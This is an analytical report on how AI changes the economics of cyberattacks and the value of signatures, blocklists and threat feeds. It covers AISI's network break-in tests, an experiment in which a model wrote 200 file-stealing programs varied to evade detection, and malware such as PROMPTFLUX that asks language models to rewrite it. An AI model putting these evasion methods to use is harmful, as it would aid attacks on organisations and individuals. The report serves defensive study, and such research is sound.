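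### Which costs AI has lowered

The cost of an attempted attack has several parts. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley includes finding victims and turning access into money. AI has affected some parts much more than others.

The best evidence is about the cost of finding a weakness. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, reports that OpenAI's older model GPT-4 could exploit published flaws for a few dollars each. Newer models can also find unpublished ones. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that OpenAI model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

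The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could break into an entire simulated network, Zero Energy, which belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps and did not plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

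Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that each model in the test started with a connection to the network but no account on its Windows systems. Each was told to obtain the stored form of the administrator's password for the research systems, and received no other guidance. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

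Several conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but nobody to respond to alerts, and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The systems lacked patches released from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was also small and had no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems, so it differed from most companies' networks. However, AISI noted that a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

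The success rate against real companies is therefore unknown, but an attacker could afford many failures. At $168 per attempt, each break-in would cost an average of $16,800 in computing if one attempt in a hundred succeeded. That could be worth spending to attack a company with valuable secrets or the means to pay a large ransom, but it would be far too much to spend on attacking most individuals.

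Attackers also have less reason to reuse exploits when flaws are cheaper to find. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, expect attackers to shift away from single, hard-to-find flaws in products with millions of users. Language models could find thousands of easier flaws in products with only thousands of users each. Reporting any one flaw would then protect fewer people.

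Code has become cheaper too. The Zero Energy models made tools as they needed them. A unique payload, the part of an attack that does the harm, can cost as little as $0.41 to $0.73. At these prices, an attacker could write new code for each person in the million-person example, if the other costs were small.

Research on the target used to take a person's time. Herley's examples of attacks that could not scale include guessing a password from the name of someone's dog and finding out where someone went to school to answer a security question. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models remove this limit. Attackers have traditionally made money from attacks that work on all victims, and models would let them tailor the attack to each one. In 2025 Carlini and colleagues judged such attacks close to practical, although some were still too expensive to use widely. Models can also research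 machines in this way, as Guan and colleagues' experimental worm did.

Text is cheaper still. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, at an average of about $2.30 per million. At that price, a 200-token message would cost about $0.0005, or roughly 2,000 personalised messages per dollar. This estimate is rough because providers charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. The cost per message is still about 16 times what personalisation was worth to the spammer in Herley's example, but a model at a twentieth of the price would be cheap enough. The cost of writing hardly matters for any fraud that earns more than a fraction of a cent per message.

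Infrastructure was already cheap before language models. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011), which traced how spammers made money, found domain names for under $1 in bulk and hosting from $30 a month. AI can do some of the work of setting up servers, but the attacker still has to rent or steal them. Giving each target its own $1 domain would double the cost of a $1 attack. In the example above, that would reduce the number of people worth attacking from a million to about 350,000. An attacker who writes new text and code for each target may therefore still use the same domains and servers for many targets.

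The cost of handling replies shaped the Nigerian emails, and language models can hold a written conversation very cheaply. It is unclear how far criminals have handed whole conversations over to them. Suppose a viable victim yields $2,000 and each correspondence costs $20. The scammer breaks even if about one in 100 people who reply is viable. If a model reduces the cost to 20 cents, one in 10,000 is enough. The scammer would then have little reason to discourage sceptics, and could replace the absurd story with a plausible one written for each recipient. Filters would no longer have the repeated story to detect, which scammers had kept because it saved them work.

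### Turning access into money

Stolen access is worth little to a criminal until somebody turns it into money. Herley points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them. Thieves therefore recruit money mules, who receive a transfer and send the money on by a method that banks cannot reverse. A mule can do this only once or twice before the transactions start to fail. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does.

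Such a limit can protect people even if attempts cost nothing. In the million-person example, attacking everyone would produce 10,000 successes. An attacker with enough mules for only 1,000 would do best to attack the richest 100,000 people, those worth more than about $460, and leave the other 900,000 alone. A cost the attacker pays only after a success has a similar effect. If emptying each account cost $200, about 65% of the population would not be worth attacking even if attempts were free.

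*Click Trajectories* measured a bottleneck of this kind. Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months in 2010. The links led to shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. The researchers grouped these shops and made more than 100 purchases to see who handled the money. The 76 purchases with transaction records went through only 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the advertised goods, weighted by the volume of spam.

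The shops could replace a blocked domain or server quickly and cheaply. But a new merchant account, which a shop needs to accept card payments, took days or weeks to arrange and involved checks by several institutions. Over the next four months, many of the shops changed banks, but almost always to one the researchers had already identified, and only one new bank appeared.

The bank was therefore a repeated feature that spammers found hard to vary. Levchenko and colleagues proposed a shared defence in which Western banks that issue credit cards would refuse certain payments to banks on a list. A few test purchases could update the list faster than the shops could open new accounts. Sending every customer a different email would not affect this defence, as long as the payments went to the same banks.

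Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported that the Norwegian parent of one Latvian bank had already stopped working with the customer concerned. It also cautioned that spammers had recovered from earlier setbacks and that much spam does not sell anything directly. The figures are also old, and apply to businesses that needed to accept cards. Extortionists who collect cryptocurrency don't need a merchant account, and spies don't need payment from their victims.

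Wang, Wu and Neumueller (2026), in *LASB*, make a similar argument about attackers who gain control of how a network such as Bitcoin agrees on its transactions. They argue that "technical control is not cashable profit", because the attacker must keep control for long enough to get money out through markets and settlement systems. This supports treating access and profit separately, but they do not measure how hard it is for ordinary criminals to cash out.

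### Many cheap attempts on one target

Cheap attempts also let an attacker try the same target repeatedly. At present this usually gains little, according to *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026), because defences that stop one copy of an attack will typically stop every other copy. AI could make each attempt different, giving each its own chance of success.

Suppose a target has *k* defences, each of which fails with probability *f*, and an attack must get past all of them. One attempt succeeds with probability *f*ᵏ. If the attacker makes *N* independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

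1 − (1 − *f*ᵏ)ᴺ

In Lohn's example, ten weak defences each fail 43% of the time, so a single attempt has about a 0.02% chance of getting through all of them. A thousand identical attempts have the same chance between them, because they all succeed or all fail, whereas a thousand independent attempts have a 19% chance of at least one getting through.

Extra defences counter this efficiently, because each one multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs. Five independent attempts against the ten defences have about a 0.1% chance of producing a breach. If the attacker made five million attempts instead, about 27 defences would keep the risk at or below that level.

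An attacker needs about 4,600 attempts on average for each success against the ten defences, which costs $230,000 at $50 per attempt but $4,600 at $1. Five more defences of the same quality would raise the cost at $1 to about $315,000, more than cancelling the fall in price. However, Lohn notes that each defence may slow people's work or annoy them.

This favourable result depends on the defences failing independently. Several products that look for known signatures may amount to a single defence against an attack without a known signature. If a tailored attack automatically gets past three of the ten defences, each attempt becomes nearly 13 times as likely to succeed. Tailoring can therefore help an attacker in two ways, by making attempts independent and by reducing the number of defences that matter.

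Lohn also considers an attacker who learns. Once this attacker finds a way past one defence, it keeps working, so they can beat the defences one at a time. With 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to beat, the attacker needs about 300 attempts. But if defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, they will almost certainly catch the attacker first. Even with 100,000 such attackers, the chance that at least one of them gets through is below 5%. Doubling the number of defences, the attempts each one takes or the chance of detection reduces that chance to about one in a hundred million.

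In this version of the model, defenders who catch an attacker also repair every defence the attacker has broken. This version therefore requires a person or automated system to investigate and respond. Zero Energy had neither, so the AI models could keep experimenting for hours without anyone removing them from the network.

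## Malware signatures

Security products look for exact copies of known malware, but they also compare files in other ways, some of which still work after an attacker has changed much of the program. If an AI model writes a new program for each victim, a signature can detect those programs only if it matches something the model does not change.

### Ways of matching a file

An exact hash is the least tolerant method, since changing any byte defeats it. The others are less precise but tolerate more change.

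A byte or text pattern covers only selected parts of a file, so the attacker can change the rest without affecting the match. Analysts often write such patterns in YARA, a language for describing malicious files. A YARA rule lists strings of text or bytes and specifies how many of them, and in what combination, a file must contain to match. To evade the rule, the attacker has to remove or disguise enough of these strings, so analysts look for strings that the malware needs and harmless files rarely contain.

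In *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware*, Roedig, Murphy and colleagues (2026) tested such rules against scripts written by Cursor, an AI coding tool. They asked Cursor for a script that copies a folder and sends it to a server, and for YARA rules to detect the script. They then asked for a version that did the same thing but evaded the rules, and then for new rules to catch it, repeating this until they had seven versions. Each new version evaded all the earlier rules, mostly by disguising text and using a different program to send the data.

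The attacker in this test could try each version against the defender's own detector. Real attackers can often get the rules too, because defenders share them widely. The rules in the test were narrow, and Roedig and colleagues think a human analyst would probably have written more general ones. Each side needed one request per round, whereas real defenders can write the next rule only after somebody has noticed the new version. Two rules about what the scripts did when they ran caught all seven versions, although the researchers had kept the folder and server named in those rules the same.

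The widely used fuzzy-hashing program ssdeep cuts a file into pieces, calculates a short value for each piece, and joins the values into one string. The file's content determines where ssdeep cuts, so inserting a few bytes moves only the nearby boundaries. Two files match if their strings are similar enough. If a program has 60 pieces, rewriting one short passage might change only one or two of them. Small changes scattered throughout the file defeat the comparison, and so does encrypting the file with a new key, which changes nearly every byte.

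Clustering by structure compares how programs are organised, such as which functions call which others or how statements nest, and ignores much of their wording. The software measures the distance between programs and groups those that are close together. If one member of a group is known malware, the others are suspect. Changing the names in the code hardly affects this method, but reorganising the code does. The analyst has to decide how close two programs must be to be grouped, because a strict limit misses variants and a loose one groups harmless software with malware.

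The method that tolerates the most variation in code uses learned representations. A neural network trained on a large amount of code converts each program into a list of numbers, and programs that do similar things should get similar lists. This can match two programs that have no lines in common. For the same reason, it may struggle to separate malware from harmless software that does a similar job. For example, a program that collects files, encrypts them and uploads them could be stealing data or making a backup. An attacker can defeat the method by finding a version of the malware whose list is very different from those of earlier versions, and can use a copy of the network to compare the lists.

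### Variation before AI

Virus writers began to vary their code long before language models existed. The first known polymorphic virus, named 1260, appeared in 1990. A polymorphic virus encrypts its main body with a different key in each copy and varies the short routine that decrypts it. In 1992 a virus writer known as Dark Avenger released a mutation engine that others could add to their own viruses. Because the decrypted body was still the same in every copy, antivirus companies responded by running suspicious files in a simulated computer until they decrypted themselves, then searching the result for a signature.

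Metamorphic malware removes this constant body by rewriting its own instructions in each generation. This requires an engine that can alter a program without breaking it, which is much harder to write than one that encrypts the program with a new key.

Many criminals instead use packers, which compress or encrypt an existing program and attach a small routine to unpack it. Legitimate companies also use packers, to make their software smaller or harder to copy, so defenders cannot simply block every packed file. In server-side polymorphism, the attacker's server makes a new file for each download. Defenders receive the files but not the engine that produced them, so they cannot study how it makes new versions, as they can when a virus carries its own engine.

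Verizon found in 2015 that most malware samples were already unique to one organisation. It explained that criminals made simple changes to give each file a new hash while its behaviour stayed the same. Because most files already had hashes not seen elsewhere, AI could make little difference to a defence that compares hashes.

Signatures survived because many of these files came from a few families. If 10,000 unique files belong to 20 families, and one pattern covers each family, 20 patterns can replace 10,000 hashes. According to Roedig and colleagues, files in a family resemble each other because attackers are short of time and skilled programmers, so they assemble malware from existing parts and toolkits, such as Zeus, Metasploit and Cobalt Strike. The finished programs contain recognisable pieces of the toolkit.

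Roedig and colleagues give no figures for how much malware still comes from toolkits, but their argument suggests that AI could make attackers less reliant on them. An attacker who can get a working program by describing it has less need for a toolkit, and a program written from scratch doesn't contain the toolkit's code. Each file could then be its own family, unless attackers keep using shared frameworks for other reasons.

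### Limits on learning signatures automatically

After worms like Slammer spread faster than analysts could respond, researchers tried to generate signatures automatically. Early systems looked for one long string that appeared in every sample of a worm and not in normal traffic, but a polymorphic worm might not contain such a string.

Newsome, Karp and Song argued in *Polygraph* (2005) that a worm that changes its code with each copy would still contain several short fixed pieces. To exploit a flaw, a message has to meet the vulnerable program's requirements. It may need certain words from a communication protocol and a value that redirects the program to the attacker's code. Each piece may be too common to serve as a signature, but the combination can be rare. Polygraph learned three kinds of signature: all the pieces in any order, all the pieces in a set order, or a weighted score of the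 pieces present. In tests on polymorphic versions of real exploits, the signatures missed few attacks and raised few false alarms.

The worm's author could not remove these fixed pieces because exploiting the flaw required them. Much malware doesn't have to exploit a flaw, because a victim installs it by mistake or an attacker starts it after breaking in. It only has to run on the victim's system, so its author has far more freedom to vary the code.

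Attackers often encrypt the code they send and put a short decoding routine in front of it. In *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (2007), Song, Locasto and colleagues argued that even short decoding routines could take too many forms for anyone to model them as a class. A ten-byte sequence has about 10²⁴ possible values, so a great many could work even if only a tiny share do. The researchers concluded that defenders would do better to model normal content and look for departures from it. Their result is compatible with *Polygraph*, since an attack can have an unpredictable decoder and still need fixed pieces elsewhere.

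An attacker can also mislead a system that learns signatures by adding decoy strings that look as typical of the attack as the strings it needs. If the system produces a signature that requires a decoy, the attacker can drop or change that decoy in the next version, and the signature will miss it. *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) proves limits on learning signatures against such attackers.

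A simplified case shows how the limit arises. Suppose the attack needs one string and the attacker hides it among 1,023 decoys, giving the learner 1,024 equally plausible candidates. If the attacker can also plant decoys in harmless traffic, each mistake the learner makes may rule out only half of the remaining candidates. Even an ideal learner can then make ten mistakes, by missing attacks or blocking harmless messages, before it finds the right string. Ten mistakes matter little if the attacker uses the same string against 10,000 targets. But if the attacker changes the required string for every target, the learner has to start again each time, and what it learned from earlier attacks doesn't help. The proof depends on the attacker having convincing decoys, and Venkataraman and colleagues also analysed conditions in which the limit is weaker.

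### An experiment with 200 AI-written programs

In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI-written malware varies and tested whether the variation defeats signatures. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write 200 programs that steal files. Each program had one part to find files, one to encrypt them, one to send them to a server, and one to combine the other three. The programs were in Lua, a scripting language, so a defender would scan the same code the model had written.

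The researchers measured only code that worked. A separate instance of the model wrote tests for each of the first three parts and sent errors back for correction. Then an ordinary program ran all four parts together in an isolated environment, decrypted the files that arrived at a mock server, and checked that they matched the originals byte for byte.

For 100 of the programs, the instructions described only what the code had to do. For the other 100, they also told the model to make the code different from earlier versions, listed aspects it could vary, and summarised what it had already tried. The list was important because, in early trials, a general request for something different often produced code that did not work.

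To compare two programs, the researchers represented each one as a tree of nested statements. They counted the fewest nodes they would have to add, remove or change to turn one tree into the other, and divided by the size of the larger tree. The resulting distance ranges from 0, for identical structures, to a maximum of 1.

| Part of the program | Mean distance, no request to differ | Mean distance, told to differ | Unclustered, told to differ | Patterns needed to catch all 100, told to differ |
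|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.35 | 0.38 | 93% | At most 2 |
| Encrypting files | 0.38 | 0.43 | 88% | At most 2 |
| Sending files | 0.24 | 0.26 | 2% | 1 |
| Combining the parts | 0.09 | 0.38 | 90% | 1 |

The model varied the first three parts considerably even without being asked. The request to differ had its largest effect on the fourth part, which the model otherwise wrote in nearly the same way each time. The request also changed the encryption more than the averages suggest. Of the 100 programs written without the request, 89 used the same general type of cipher, while all 100 written with it used different designs, each at least 0.26 apart from every other.

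The fourth column of the table comes from a clustering algorithm that forms a group only where several samples lie close together. In three of the four parts, it left 88 to 93% of the samples outside any group, so an analyst who relied on these groups to recognise a family would have missed most of it.

These percentages depend heavily on how close two samples must be to count as neighbours. An automatic procedure chose this cutoff separately for each comparison. It chose 0.125 for the code that finds files and 0.35 for the code that sends them, which helps to explain why the algorithm grouped so little of the finding code and nearly all of the sending code. Without the request to differ, the cutoff for the sending code was 0.05 and 81% of it was left ungrouped, although the average distance between samples was almost the same. A defender could use a larger cutoff throughout, at the risk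 of grouping harmless programs with the malware. The experiment included no harmless programs, so it doesn't show how large that risk is.

The researchers also compared the programs using a learned representation of code. For three of the four parts, it put all 100 programs in one group, although they were meant to differ. Hortea and colleagues count this as a failure because the method could not tell the variants apart. But the grouping could help a shared defence, since a new variant would be placed near those that earlier victims had reported. Its usefulness would depend on whether ordinary backup and file-transfer programs are placed there too, which the researchers did not test.

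The best results came from the simplest method, which was to search for sequences of one to ten consecutive code elements that many of the programs shared. For the sending and combining parts, one sequence was enough to catch every sample, whether or not the model had tried to vary its code. The other two parts needed two or three sequences at most. Every complete program includes the combining part, so a defender who has the right sequence for that part can catch them all. In the reuse model, each program would count as a new variant with one target if the defender matched hashes, but the whole campaign would count as one variant if the defender matched this sequence.

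The shared sequences came from the connections between the parts, including the names of the files that the combining part loads, the name of the function that sends data, and the order in which the program reads its settings. The model had to keep these connections because Hortea and colleagues specified them in their instructions, so that parts written separately would fit together. They nevertheless write that the model treats the connections as immutable.

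The experiment is therefore good evidence that an attacker's production process can leave a repeated feature in programs that otherwise look unrelated, but weak evidence that AI-written malware generally has one. Hortea and colleagues expect that a model asked to write the program in one piece would not produce these fixed connections, making static detection harder. They did not make any programs this way.

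They also did not test their patterns on harmless software. They did exclude sequences made up entirely of Lua's own vocabulary, which removes the most obvious false alarms. A pattern based on an unusual file name would probably be safe to use, but one based on how a program reads its settings might match many ordinary scripts. They conclude that fuzzy hashes remain effective, though they tested none. They did not cover behavioural detection.

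Hortea and colleagues put the average cost of a program at $0.41 without the request to differ and $0.73 with it. These figures are on the low side because they assume a discount for text that the prompts repeat. At list price, they would be $0.44 and $1.16. They also cover only the 866 calls that wrote code, excluding 670 calls that tested it.

The researchers also tried seven small models that anyone can download, asking them only for the part that finds files. The five smallest never succeeded, and the best produced working code in 5.1% of attempts. Hortea and colleagues conclude that attackers still need leading commercial models. But the largest of the seven had only 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output), and many downloadable models are far larger. Guan and colleagues' experimental worm also used a downloadable model to plan its attacks.

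### Loaders that change every few days

*Promptmorphism* describes fast variation in real campaigns. Gen Digital coined the term for using a language model to rewrite a loader repeatedly. It contrasts this with server-side polymorphism, which usually keeps the same program and changes its packing or encryption. A language model can reorganise the code, change which system functions it calls and replace the helper routines, so unpacking the file no longer exposes a familiar program.

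A loader suits rewriting because it has a small job and meets more defences than any other part of the attack. Mail gateways, reputation services and antivirus programs may all examine it before the main malware arrives. If rewriting gives the attackers a few hours or days before defenders have a reliable signature, the rest of the attack can go ahead.

The loader that Gen Digital followed delivered at least two kinds of malware, Wincir and Stealc. Most of its changes were to where and how it stored its encrypted payload, and packers and automated build systems can make all of them. The case shows that new variants appeared rapidly, but it does not show that a model rewrote the program's logic. Gen Digital itself cautions that not all such loaders are written by AI.

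The company suggests that some features may outlast the loader's code, including how the loader fetches the next stage, the format of its settings, and decryption routines that stay the same between waves. It also suggests that reusing prompts may give an attacker's loaders new similarities, much as the fixed connections did in Hortea and colleagues' experiment. It publishes no detection rates for any of these features, so their value is uncertain.

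### Malware that calls a language model while it runs

In the cases so far, attackers finish each program before sending it. Some malware instead queries a language model from the victim's computer for new code or commands. In principle, this could produce a different program on every machine and a new one every hour.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, which Google found in June 2025. PROMPTFLUX is a program for installing other malware, and it was designed to ask Google's Gemini model for versions of its own code that antivirus software would miss. One version was meant to rewrite itself completely every hour. But its makers had disabled the function that would install the new code, and the malware could not yet compromise a device or network. Google judged that it was still in development and shut down the accounts and other resources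 behind it.

PROMPTFLUX also shows why a program that rewrites itself cannot change everything. It instructed Gemini to keep the access key for the AI service, a decoy program, and the instructions for the next rewrite. Without these, the next version could not continue the rewriting. Defenders could search for these parts, unless each rewrite disguised them in a new way.

APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, did use another program, PROMPTSTEAL, in real operations against Ukraine, whose national cyber response team named it LAMEHUG. The malware prompted Qwen2.5-Coder, a downloadable model running on an online service, to write commands that collected documents and information about the computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in live operations. The commands could differ each time, but the prompts were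 fixed text inside the program and specified where to put the stolen files. Later samples disguised more of the code.

Attackers have since tried several other designs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) described HONESTCUE, malware that requests the code for its second stage from Gemini and runs it in memory. A scanner that examines files on disk would miss that code. The request to Gemini does not look malicious on its own, so it would also be a poor basis for a signature. One person or a small group appeared to be testing the malware, and Google had seen no AI technique that fundamentally changed the threat.

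The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* covers two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that Russian-linked attackers used against Ukrainian organisations. A language model had filled both in advance with harmless code to hide the malicious part, so neither has to call a model for its disguise while it runs. Such filler makes a file look less like known malware, but it can itself be distinctive. For example, LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times, and comments in CANFAIL label blocks of code that have no use.

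The same edition describes PROMPTSPY, a backdoor for Android phones. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen, and Gemini returns the taps and swipes to perform. Its operators can replace the access key and a server address remotely without sending out a new program. A signature based on either would stop matching as soon as they replaced it.

*The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program built to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. It leaves even more decisions to AI: it asks up to four models what to do next and takes the action with the most votes, without needing further orders from a person. Talos, the Cisco security research group where Fetterman works, could not confirm that anyone had used it in an attack. The public version contained dummy access keys, so the researchers never saw the whole system work. The models choose from a limited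 set of actions, and their votes can change the order of events on each machine. But the program's file stays the same, so ordinary signatures can still detect it.

Malware of this kind has grown more slowly than some researchers expected. About a year after LAMEHUG, Fetterman had found only about nine named families, some of them research projects, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). A new search tool then found about 20 more samples.

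Other counts differ greatly because they measure different things. Arctic Wolf, a security company, searched malware collections and found more than 22,000 distinct files that matched its YARA rules for AI-related features between February 2025 and February 2026. The rules cover both code that appears to be AI-written and malware that contacts an AI model. The count shows that much AI-assisted malware has features a rule can match, but not how much lacks them, because the rules would have missed such malware.

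Some samples in a collection may also never have been used in a real attack. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 samples with some connection to AI, including ordinary malware that only used an AI product's name. Only 12 had appeared on computers protected by products from Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company, and existing methods raised alerts for all 12. Most of the others were demonstrations, research code or samples that organisations had used to test their defences.

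This is reassuring about early AI-related malware, but it is weak evidence about malware that calls a model while running. Unit 42 describes none of the five families it found on customers' computers as doing so. Its data from those computers ends in June 2025, before Ukraine reported LAMEHUG and before HONESTCUE appeared. Most of the 12 samples were builds of FunkSec, ransomware that researchers think was written partly with AI. Its makers compiled at least seven builds in six days, but the builds shared a codebase and evaded defences in similar ways.

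When malware calls an AI model, the call can create a repeated feature. CAIRN, the search tool that found the extra samples, looks for traces of AI use such as prompts, access keys and the addresses of AI services. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) explains that the tool works from information others have already extracted from a file, so researchers need not download or run the malware. CAIRN's YARA rules have three levels. The first establishes only that a file is related to AI, the second looks for combinations that suggest malicious use, and the third looks for the marks of a known malware family.

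The first level would be useless for blocking files, because much legitimate software contacts the same AI services. Attackers can change the more specific traces more easily, by rewording or encrypting a prompt or by replacing a key. They can avoid the commercial services by running a model on the victim's computer, but they then need software and model files that Fetterman also searches for. Many computers could not run a capable model, and one that did would have to hold a file of several gigabytes or more.

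## Blocklists and threat feeds

An attacker who writes a new program for every victim still needs a server to receive the stolen files, and a fake sign-in page needs an address that people can visit. Blocklists record these addresses and rely on attackers reusing them. An entry works against any file or message that leads to the address, however much the contents vary, but only if the attacker keeps using the address after it is listed.

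### From the first victim to the browser warning

Many fake sign-in pages load images or scripts from the website of the company they imitate, so the real company's records show when people visit the fake page. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used records of this kind from a large financial company for the year ending in September 2019. It matched the visits to 404,628 phishing addresses and to customers whose accounts attackers later entered or used for fraud. The table shows the average course of an attack, where "detection" means that the address appeared in a feed of known phishing sites.

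| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 h 42 min before detection | The attackers test the site |
| 8 h 44 min before detection | The first victim visits |
| 1 hour after detection | Browser warnings have cut the attack's success to 72% of its earlier level |
| 2 hours after detection | Success is down to 44% |
| 7 hours after detection | Success settles below 10% |
| 12 h 26 min after detection | The last victim visits |

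The sites had deceived 63% of their victims before detection. Faster warnings could have helped only the other 37%.

Several things can delay detection. Somebody has to report the address, and then a person or program has to visit the page and confirm it is malicious. Most phishing sites try to prevent this by cloaking, which means showing a harmless page to any visitor that looks like a security scanner. They also use redirects, so the emails link to other addresses that attackers can replace without moving the page. Of the phishing emails that Oest and colleagues could match to a site, only 4% contained the address of the final page.

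After confirmation, the address still has to reach people's browsers. Chrome used to check a list stored on each device, which Google updated every 30 to 60 minutes. According to Google's *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome*, the average malicious site exists for less than 10 minutes, so many sites would vanish between updates. That average is much shorter than the 21 hours between the first and last victims in the table, probably because it includes many sites that hardly anyone visited. In 2024 Google began checking addresses in real time against a list on its servers. This removes most of the delay in distribution but doesn't shorten the time it takes to find a site. gHacks' *Google enables real time checks in Chrome's Safe Browsing security feature* reported that Firefox stayed on the older version of Google's list and that Microsoft kept its own list for Edge.

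Blocklists can still protect many people if they catch the largest attacks. In Oest and colleagues' data, the largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims. The largest ran for 259 days on one hacked website, under 41 reported addresses. Attackers can create new addresses at no cost by changing the part after the domain name, so blocking the whole domain catches many more of them than blocking exact addresses.

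### What browser protection caught in 2026

More recent figures suggest that confirming that a site is malicious is now a bigger problem than distributing the warning. In *ReDence*, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that explores a website, checks its claims and reports the evidence. For four weeks in October 2026, they ran it on domains that had just received a security certificate. It investigated 552,809 working sites and flagged 4,054, of which the researchers confirmed 4,042 as scams.

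When the system found these sites, Google Safe Browsing, the list Chrome uses to warn users, covered 16% of them. Microsoft's list and two popular browser extensions did about as well, and all four together covered 27.5%. The researchers immediately reported every site to all four services. A week later, Google's coverage had risen to 33%, and the best of the four, Norton Safe Web, had reached 46%. Some of the sites had gone offline in the meantime, so the services may have had no chance to confirm them.

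Protection depended heavily on the type of scam. Between them, the four services initially recognised 61% of the sites that tried to steal passwords or other credentials, but only 17% of the rest, which included fake shops, loans and jobs. Google took a median of 30 hours to flag sites impersonating banks and 96 hours to flag fake shops. A fake shop doesn't have to imitate a known company, and its customers may wait weeks for a parcel before they realise they have a reason to report it.

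These percentages cover only the sites that Kaur and colleagues' system found. They leave out any sites that the four services caught but the system missed, so they probably understate how many scam sites the services catch overall.

### Why threat feeds have so little in common

A browser's blocklist automatically protects everyone who uses the browser. A threat feed is a regularly updated collection of indicators that an organisation loads into its own firewall or monitoring software. Some feeds are free, some are shared within a sector or trusted group, and some are sold. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) found that leading vendors charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Paid indicators often come with reports on the attackers behind them, and customers can ask the vendor's analysts questions.

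Three studies compared feeds and found little overlap. If the feeds recorded the same attacks, they should contain many of the same addresses. Bouwman and colleagues compared two leading paid feeds, for 22 groups of attackers that both vendors tracked. Metcalf and Spring had earlier compared dozens of lists in *Blacklist Ecosystem Analysis Spanning Jan 2012 to Jun 2014*, and Li, Dunn and colleagues, in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, sorted feeds by type of attack before comparing them.

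| Study | What it compared | Data from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and Spring | 18 lists of domains and 67 of internet addresses | 2013–2014 | 96% of domains and 82% of addresses were on only one list |
| Li and colleagues | 47 feeds of internet addresses | 2017–2018 | 73% to over 97% of addresses were in only one feed, depending on the type of attack |
| Bouwman and colleagues | Two paid feeds, for the same 22 groups | 2013–2018 | The feeds shared 2.5% to 4% of their indicators |

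There are two possible explanations. Each feed may miss most attacks, in which case defenders would gain by sharing more. Or attackers may already use different addresses for different victims, so sharing one victim's addresses would not protect anyone else.

In the oldest study, most domains were on only one list partly because one list was much larger than the rest. It held 24.1 million of the 30.8 million domains that Metcalf and Spring collected, while the other 17 lists had fewer than nine million entries combined. Most domains would have been on only one list even if every entry on the other lists had also been on the largest. Metcalf and Spring thought that the lists differed because each covered a particular kind of activity, detected by a particular method from a particular part of the internet.

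The clearest evidence that feeds miss attacks comes from scanning, in which a machine probes many internet addresses for weaknesses. A scanner does not change its own address for each target. Li and colleagues recorded three months of traffic to more than 16 million largely unused addresses, where almost any visitor is suspicious, and counted 20.7 million scanning machines. All the scanning feeds together listed fewer than 2% of them. The feeds listed only about 10% of the machines that had probed at least 10,000 of the monitored addresses in a day. Some feeds may have left out scanners they considered harmless, but such a large gap suggests that they missed most of this activity.

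The evidence is less clear for skilled groups that choose their targets. Suppose two vendors each find 100 addresses belonging to one group, and eight are on both lists, or about 4% of all the addresses found. If both vendors had sampled the group's addresses at random, each would have found about 8% of them, and the group would have about 1,250 in total. But vendors get much of their information from their own customers. If the group uses separate addresses for separate victims, the two lists will share little even if each vendor finds nearly every address used against its customers. Bouwman and colleagues' figures are consistent with either explanation.

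The browser services in Kaur and colleagues' study agreed much more often. Their individual coverage figures imply that a site flagged by at least one of the four was flagged by about 2.5 of them on average. Lists can therefore overlap substantially when they look for the same kind of threat among publicly accessible sites. They can also miss the same sites, and adding a second browser service helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

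Delays between feeds reduce the value of the indicators they share. When an indicator appeared in both paid feeds, the second vendor listed it an average of more than a month after the first. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) compared other phishing lists with the one kept by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that usually listed domains first. One of the other lists followed after a median of 64 days, and another after more than two years. An entry added this late is useful only against attackers who keep or return to their old domains. Some attackers do seem to keep their servers. In three of the malware feeds that Li and colleagues studied, over 40% of the entries had also been in the same feed two years earlier, though some of these entries may have been out of date.

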